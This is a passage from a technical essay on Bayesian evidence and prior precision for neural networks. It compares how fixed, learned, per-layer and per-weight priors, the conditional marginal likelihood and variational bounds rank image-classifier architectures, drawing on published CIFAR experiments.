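The high evidence also does not explain why ensembles predict well. A prior that puts all its mass on one overfitted network has the same evidence as the whole ensemble, and Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that their result gives no way to choose between such priors. They suggest that when learning a prior, too much flexibility is probably better than too little, but say the reason is unclear. A richer prior might express uncertainty better, or ensembles might do well because they avoid the approximations that other Bayesian networks need.

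A simpler explanation, which does not involve the evidence, is that averaging the networks' predictions can lower the loss. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of uncertainty in forecasts of the El Niño climate cycle, notes that an ensemble's loss is never higher than the average loss of its members. If two networks give the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their log scores average −1.20, but the averaged probability of 0.5 scores higher, at −0.69. The networks in an ensemble agree on the training data and disagree elsewhere, so the gain appears on new data, where the evidence cannot measure it.

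This guarantee compares the ensemble with its members, not with a well-regularised network, so the members still have to be reasonably good. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues also cite Abe and colleagues, who found that a single larger network with the same accuracy has equally good uncertainty estimates. This suggests ensembles do well mainly because averaging makes them more accurate.

In response to the same result, *Last Layer Empirical Bayes* (2025) tries a less extreme prior. It learns a flexible prior for the last layer only, using an invertible transformation that prevents the prior from collapsing to a spike.

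### One precision or thousands

With a prior mean of zero and a single δ, the only spike the prior can form is at zero, when δ is infinite. A network with all its weights at zero gives the same output for every input, so it cannot overfit.

The linear model with one noisy measurement z per weight shows the effect of adding settings. The next table gives average scores per weight, for a large number of weights, when the settings are chosen to maximize the evidence. It assumes that the true weights come from a Gaussian with variance 1 and that the noise variance is also 1.

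| Settings chosen by the evidence | Log evidence | Held-out, plug-in | Held-out, posterior predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared δ | −1.77 | −1.67 | −1.62 |
| A δ for each weight | −1.50 | −1.78 | −1.72 |
| A mean and a δ for each weight | −0.92 | −1.92 | −1.92 |

The evidence rises down the table while both held-out scores fall. When each weight has a separate δ, the earlier rule for v uses that weight's own z² instead of the average. About half of the weights become exactly zero, and the large measurements hardly shrink. For example, a measurement of 3 gives an estimate of 2.67, compared with 1.5 under the shared δ. When each weight's prior mean is also free, the prior becomes a spike on the measurement. The predictions are then the same as with no prior, but the error bars are narrower.

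For 1,000 weights, fitting one shared δ raises the total log evidence by only about half a nat above its value at the true δ. Fitting a separate δ for each weight raises it by about 265 nats, all from matching the priors to this particular sample. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, argue that random variation in a selection score can matter as much as bias, because optimising the score also fits that variation. The same is true of cross-validation scores.

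A few extra settings can still help. In the two earlier linear examples with unequal directions, giving one δ to the well-determined weights and another to the poorly determined ones would lower the squared error from 0.60 to 0.50 in the first example and from 0.87 to 0.70 in the second. No single δ can do as well. Each δ summarises many weights, so it can be estimated accurately from the evidence.

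Lotfi and colleagues use generalisation bounds to quantify the effect of searching over priors. A bound that has to hold for k candidate priors at once is looser, as if the KL penalty had grown by log k. For Immer's regression network, trying 100 values of a single δ would add 4.6 nats. Trying every combination of those values would add 28 nats with a separate δ for each of the six weight layers, and about 12,300 with one for each of the 2,676 weights. This kind of bound gives no guarantee when an optimiser searches over a continuous range of settings.

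By this measure, using one δ per layer is much closer to using a single δ than to using one per weight. It lets the prior adapt to layers of different sizes, while most of the δs are each shared by hundreds of weights. But the theory doesn't establish how many δs are safe, and Lotfi and colleagues regard the choice of one per layer as arbitrary.

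## Image classifiers with fixed and learned prior precision

Image classifiers can have tens of millions of weights, so small changes in each weight's contribution to the log evidence add up to a large difference. This difference can determine which of two networks has the higher evidence.

### Learning the precision during training

Testing a grid of δ values means training a separate network for each one, which is expensive for image classifiers. Immer and colleagues learn δ during a single training run instead:

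1. Train the weights in the usual way, with the current δ setting the weight decay.
2. After an initial period, pause every few epochs (passes through the training data) and compute the Laplace estimate of the evidence at the current weights.
3. Keep the weights fixed and adjust δ by several steps of gradient ascent on that estimate.
4. Return to training with the new δ.

The same steps can tune the noise variance or a separate δ for each layer. Gradient ascent can't choose between architectures, so Immer and colleagues train each candidate and pick the one with the highest final estimate.

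For fixed weights and curvatures, the marginal likelihood estimate peaks when each layer's prior precision is δ = t/‖w‖², where t is the layer's effective number of weights. A layer with t = 500 and ‖w‖² = 50 would get δ = 10. Training with a larger δ shrinks the weights that contribute little to the fit, which tends to raise the next δ, until further shrinkage would harm the fit too much.

The estimate needs the determinant of the curvature matrix. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, this matrix has 262,144 rows and about 69 billion entries. Immer and colleagues use a Kronecker-factored approximation (KFAC), which replaces it with two 512 × 512 matrices and ignores interactions between layers. If the two matrices have curvatures qᵢ and rⱼ along their principal directions, the layer's Occam penalty is

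½ Σᵢⱼ log(1 + qᵢrⱼ/δ)

They compared about 40 networks of varying width and depth on each data set. Networks with higher evidence tended to have higher test accuracy, and among those with similar accuracy, the smaller ones tended to have higher evidence. They also compared two networks with the same architecture, one with learned precisions and one that had overfitted. The overfitted network had higher training accuracy but lower test accuracy, and its estimated evidence was lower. They report that the method outperformed cross-validation, especially in how well the predicted probabilities matched the actual error rates.

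### The same comparison with fixed precisions

Lotfi and colleagues followed the same set-up but first held δ fixed. They used 25 architectures, some plain convolutional networks and others residual networks (ResNets), in which blocks of layers add their output to their input. The data were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes. Test accuracy was based on the averaged predictions of 20 networks drawn from the Laplace posterior. Lotfi and colleagues computed Spearman's rank correlation between evidence and accuracy, which is 1 if the architectures are in the same order on both measures and −1 if the orders are opposite.

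On CIFAR-100, the correlation was positive at δ = 100 and became increasingly negative as δ fell to 0.1 and 0.001. The networks' accuracy barely changed.

The results for posterior predictive log likelihood were no better. On CIFAR-10, it had almost no correlation with the evidence under strong priors and a negative correlation under weak priors. On CIFAR-100, the correlation changed sign around δ = 0.1, where it was still positive among the ResNets but already negative among the plain networks.

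The training set-up probably explains why δ had so little effect on accuracy. With 50,000 training images and an averaged loss, δ = 0.1 corresponds to a weight decay coefficient of 0.000002. Lotfi and colleagues trained for 250 epochs in batches of 128 images, with an initial learning rate of 0.01. Over that run, weight decay alone would shrink a weight by at most about 0.2% at δ = 0.1 and 0.002% at δ = 0.001, or about ten times as much with the momentum that many optimisers use. Both settings therefore produce nearly the same network. The experiment reveals little about overfitting from weak priors, but it isolates the direct effect of δ on the evidence.

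In a second experiment, Lotfi and colleagues trained six architectures on subsets of CIFAR-10 with 250 to 45,000 images. The smallest network, LeNet, had 62,006 weights and the largest, VGG19, had 20 million. The marginal likelihood correlated positively with posterior predictive log likelihood on the small subsets and negatively on the large ones. GoogLeNet did relatively well with few images but fell behind ResNet-18 with more.

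The prior probably did not weaken as the data grew. Lotfi and colleagues kept the weight decay coefficient at 0.0005. If the loss was averaged over the training images, the prior precision δ rose from 0.125 with 250 images to 22.5 with 45,000. If they also used this prior to compute the evidence, the correlation turned negative even though the prior was getting stronger.

### Why weak priors favour small networks

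The Occam penalty in the Laplace estimate has a term ½ log(1 + c/δ) for each direction in weight space, where c is the curvature in that direction and δ is the prior precision. Suppose one network has 100,000 weights, another has a million, and every curvature is 1. The table shows the larger network's extra penalty per image for a training set of 50,000 images.

| δ | Penalty per weight | Extra penalty per image |
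|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 21.6 |
| 0.001 | 3.5 | 62.2 |

A network that guesses among 100 classes has a log likelihood of −4.6 per image, and a perfect network has 0. The larger network can therefore gain at most about 4.6 nats per image over a smaller one that does no worse than guessing. At δ = 100, a modest improvement in fit offsets the extra penalty of 0.09. At δ = 0.1, no improvement is enough, and the evidence ranks the networks by size, smallest first. Larger networks usually classify images better, so the evidence becomes negatively correlated with accuracy. This example omits the weight decay penalty, but it matches a finding from the six-network experiment, where the evidence correlated negatively with the number of weights.

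In the small networks with one output, the GGN could penalise at most one direction per training point. This limit is loose on CIFAR-100, where 50,000 images with 100 classes allow about 5 million directions, and KFAC can penalise more directions than the limit allows.

Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments depend on an approximation but note that the results resemble those of their exact examples, which were regression models. In classification, however, the exact evidence normally levels off as δ shrinks, while the Laplace estimate keeps falling and covers only one of a network's many solutions. The networks with δ = 0.1 or less were also probably not close to their MAP estimates, because training ended before weight decay could take effect. The negative correlations are therefore a strong argument against comparing architectures by the Laplace estimate under a weak fixed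 prior, but a much weaker one against the exact evidence.

### One precision or one per layer

Lotfi and colleagues learned δ with Immer's procedure, updating it every five epochs. The learned priors were strong, and the overall correlation between evidence and accuracy became positive. The correlation was higher with a separate δ for each layer than with one for the whole network. With a single δ, the correlation was still negative among the plain convolutional networks and became positive only when the researchers included the ResNets.

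Suppose, for example, that three plain networks all have lower accuracy and lower evidence than three ResNets. Accuracy and evidence rank the plain networks in opposite orders but the ResNets in the same order. The rank correlation is then −1 among the plain networks but 0.77 across all six. Some of the correlation in Immer's plots may likewise come from large differences between families of networks, which would make the evidence less useful for choosing within a family.

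A shared δ can distort the comparison because weight sizes differ between layers. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights of typical size 1 in one layer and a million of typical size 0.03 in another, and the data determine them all well. The best separate precisions are about 1 and 1,000, while the best shared precision is about 500. Sharing lowers the log evidence by about 343,000 nats, or 6.9 per image with 50,000 images. This loss depends on the shapes of the layers, not on how well the network predicts, so it can easily change the ranking of architectures.

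A symmetry of ReLU networks gives a reason to use one δ per layer, which Lotfi and colleagues consider an arbitrary choice. In a plain ReLU network without biases, doubling all the weights in one layer and halving those in the next leaves every output unchanged. If each layer has its own δ, also dividing the first layer's δ by 4 and multiplying the next layer's by 4 leaves the evidence estimate unchanged. The highest estimate therefore doesn't depend on how training happened to divide the scale between layers, as it would with a shared δ.

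### Networks with normalisation layers

Many image networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network to a standard size. Multiplying the weights that feed such a layer by any positive number therefore does not change the output. These networks have no MAP estimate, because shrinking those weights always reduces the weight decay penalty without harming the fit. In practice, training stops with these weights at some arbitrary scale.

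The evidence estimate depends on that scale. Halving the weights leaves the network's predictions unchanged, but a given change in one weight then has twice the effect on the output, so the curvatures are four times as large. Each well-determined weight therefore adds ½ log 4 = 0.69 nats to the Occam penalty, and a million such weights add about 693,000 nats.

Antorán and colleagues showed in *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (2022) that the best δ for these weights is proportional to 1/k². If the weights are half as large, a δ four times as large exactly cancels the change in both the Occam penalty and the weight decay penalty. This works only if the other weights can keep their own δ, so they recommend a separate δ for each group of weights whose scale doesn't affect the output. Their analysis covers batch, layer and group normalisation, and some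 networks designed to work without normalisation. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) presents the same analysis for networks in which only some of the weights can be rescaled without changing the output.

This problem probably does not explain the negative correlation among Lotfi's plain convolutional networks, which used a special initialisation instead of batch normalisation. But it may have affected the six-network experiment, because the standard versions of ResNet-18 and DenseNet121 include normalisation layers.

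### Updating the precision before training ends

The Laplace formula assumes that the weights are at the MAP estimate, but Immer's procedure applies it while they are still changing. Let g be the gradient of the log posterior at the current weights and H = C + δI, the matrix in the Laplace formula. Integrating the quadratic approximation around these weights gives the usual estimate plus

½ gᵀH⁻¹g

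This term is zero at the MAP estimate and positive elsewhere. Immer and colleagues tried a different estimate based on local integration, but it gave poor results and needed more computation.

In *Online Laplace Model Selection Revisited*, Lin, Antorán and Hernández-Lobato (2023) justified the simpler method by proving that it maximises a lower bound on a version of the evidence corrected to drop the assumption that the weights are at a MAP estimate. Both the simpler and the corrected methods can converge to points where the weights are a MAP estimate and δ maximises the Laplace evidence. Errors early in training therefore do no lasting harm if training ends at such a point.

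Lin and colleagues found that networks roughly reached MAP estimates on small regression data sets from the UCI repository. Learning the precisions prevented overfitting and gave better results than stopping training when validation error began to rise. This is direct evidence that learned precisions can control overfitting, but the networks used all the data at every training step. Image classifiers usually train on small batches and may stop much further from a MAP estimate.

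### Results with the conditional marginal likelihood

The conditional marginal likelihood, Lotfi and colleagues' remedy, removes most of the direct effect of δ. If the curvatures grow in proportion to the number of images, a well-determined weight lowers the log evidence by ½ log(c/δ) for the full training set and by ½ log(0.8c/δ) for the first 80%. The log probability of the last 20% given the first 80% is the difference between the two log evidences, so the weight lowers it by 0.11 nats for any δ.

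Subtracting two Laplace estimates would still penalise networks for having many weights, so Lotfi and colleagues estimated the score from predictions:

1. They trained each network on 80% of the training data and fitted a Laplace posterior to the same images.
2. They multiplied the posterior covariance by a factor T, chosen for the best accuracy on another 5%. The best T was usually between 0.001 and 0.1.
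3. They scored the remaining 15% by averaging over 20 networks drawn from the rescaled posterior.

The score correlated positively with test accuracy and test log likelihood on both CIFAR data sets for a wide range of δ. The main exceptions were the largest plain networks, which were accurate but overconfident. The correlation improved when each network's outputs were divided by a constant to make its probabilities more realistic.

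Lotfi and colleagues also estimated the score without the Laplace approximation. They used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to the training steps so that the weights approximate posterior samples. At δ = 100, 1 and 0.0001, the results for plain networks were similar, again except for the largest ones.

The conditional marginal likelihood can also replace the evidence as a training objective. Lotfi and colleagues trained deep kernels with each objective on one image task and tested them on a related one. In one experiment, the task was to estimate the angle of a person's head, and the test set contained different people from the training set. In the other, the task was to recognise handwritten characters, and the test characters came from a different data set.

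| Task and kernel | Trained on the evidence | Trained on the conditional score |
|---|---|---|
| Head angle, standard kernel (squared error) | 0.12 | 0.066 |
| Head angle, spectral kernel (squared error) | 0.10 | 0.076 |
| Characters, cosine kernel (accuracy) | 73.1% | 75.3% |
| Characters, cosine kernel with batch normalisation (accuracy) | 75.1% | 76.0% |
| Characters, linear kernel (accuracy) | 76.0% | 75.6% |

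The conditional score did better in four of the five comparisons. The head-angle results are uncertain because the reported margins of error for the conditional score (0.08 and 0.05) are larger than the improvements.

### Does the conditional score add anything to a validation loss?

In *A Critical Exploration of "Bayesian Model Selection, Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization in Neural Networks"*, a 2024 post for the ICLR blog track, Kirsch challenges the assumptions and evaluation in Lotfi's paper. In particular, Kirsch questions whether the conditional marginal likelihood is suitable and effective for deep networks.

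A validation loss scores each new point separately, whereas the conditional marginal likelihood scores the whole set jointly. In an earlier poster, Kirsch explained that the two scores converge, per point, as the data grows, but warned that they may still differ even on a large data set.

Twenty sampled networks are too few to estimate the joint score well. On CIFAR, 15% of the training data is 7,500 images, so two networks whose log likelihoods differ by only 0.01 per image differ by 75 nats in total. With gaps this large, the best of the 20 networks accounts for almost all of the average joint probability. The estimate is then close to that network's log likelihood minus log 20 (about 3 nats), and it includes almost none of the benefit of combining different networks' predictions. Averaging the probabilities separately for each image avoids this problem but gives an ordinary validation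 score.

Lotfi and colleagues call the conditional marginal likelihood a joint likelihood in the main text, but in the appendix they describe the computed quantity as "simply" the log predictive likelihood of the 15%, averaged over 20 samples.

The choice of T also complicates the comparison with the evidence. Lotfi and colleagues used the labels of 2,500 held-out images to choose a T that makes the posterior predict well, but they describe no similar tuning for the evidence estimate. A T between 0.001 and 0.1 makes the posterior 3 to 32 times narrower in every direction. If they used the same rescaling for the test predictions, the narrower posterior would also help explain why accuracy depended so little on δ.

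In the extended version of Lotfi's paper, a validation loss based on averaged predictions correlated with test accuracy about as well as the conditional marginal likelihood did. A plug-in validation loss was less reliable. It tracked test accuracy among the plain networks but not among the ResNets, and its overall correlation had the wrong sign under weak priors. The conditional marginal likelihood's advantage over the plug-in loss therefore probably came from averaging the predictions rather than from scoring the images jointly.

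Lotfi and colleagues reply that they never intended the score to be very different from cross-validation, and that its practical advantage is in learning many settings at once by gradient methods. The deep kernel results somewhat support this use. Their results give little reason to prefer the score for ranking trained image classifiers over a validation loss with averaged predictions, which also requires held-out data.

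### Giving the data more weight

Variational methods also approximate the evidence. They replace the posterior with a simpler distribution and maximise a lower bound on the log evidence. This bound is the average log likelihood under the simpler distribution minus that distribution's KL divergence from the prior. Immer and colleagues note that an earlier attempt to choose settings with this bound gave worse results.

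The number of weights explains why the bound can fail. Suppose a network with 11.2 million weights, about the size of ResNet-18, has 1,000 training images in ten classes. Moving from random guesses to perfect predictions would gain 1,000 × log 10, or about 2,300 nats. Let the approximate posterior have the same variance s² for every weight, and choose the prior variance v that maximises the bound. The KL penalty is then

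(P/2) log(v/s²)

where P is the number of weights. To keep this below 2,300 nats, v can exceed s² by at most 0.04%. The typical change that the network learns in a weight can then be only about 2% of the random variation in that weight. A network with so much noise in its weights is unlikely to fit the images well, so the bound favours a prior that hardly lets the network learn.

*Learning the Regularization Strength for Deep Fine-Tuning via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective* (2024) modifies the bound for fine-tuning a network already trained on other images. It gives the fit term more weight than the KL penalty. In classification the log likelihood is never positive, so multiplying it by a number above 1 still gives a lower bound on the log evidence, though a looser one. In the example, multiplying the fit term by P/N, about 11,200, would allow v to be up to 100 times s². The learned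 changes could then be about ten times as large as the random variation.

When data were plentiful, the method achieved competitive accuracy with less total training. But multiplying the fit by 11,200 amounts to treating each image as 11,200 independent observations. The method's success therefore supports learning δ from the training data, but not doing so by maximising the ordinary evidence.
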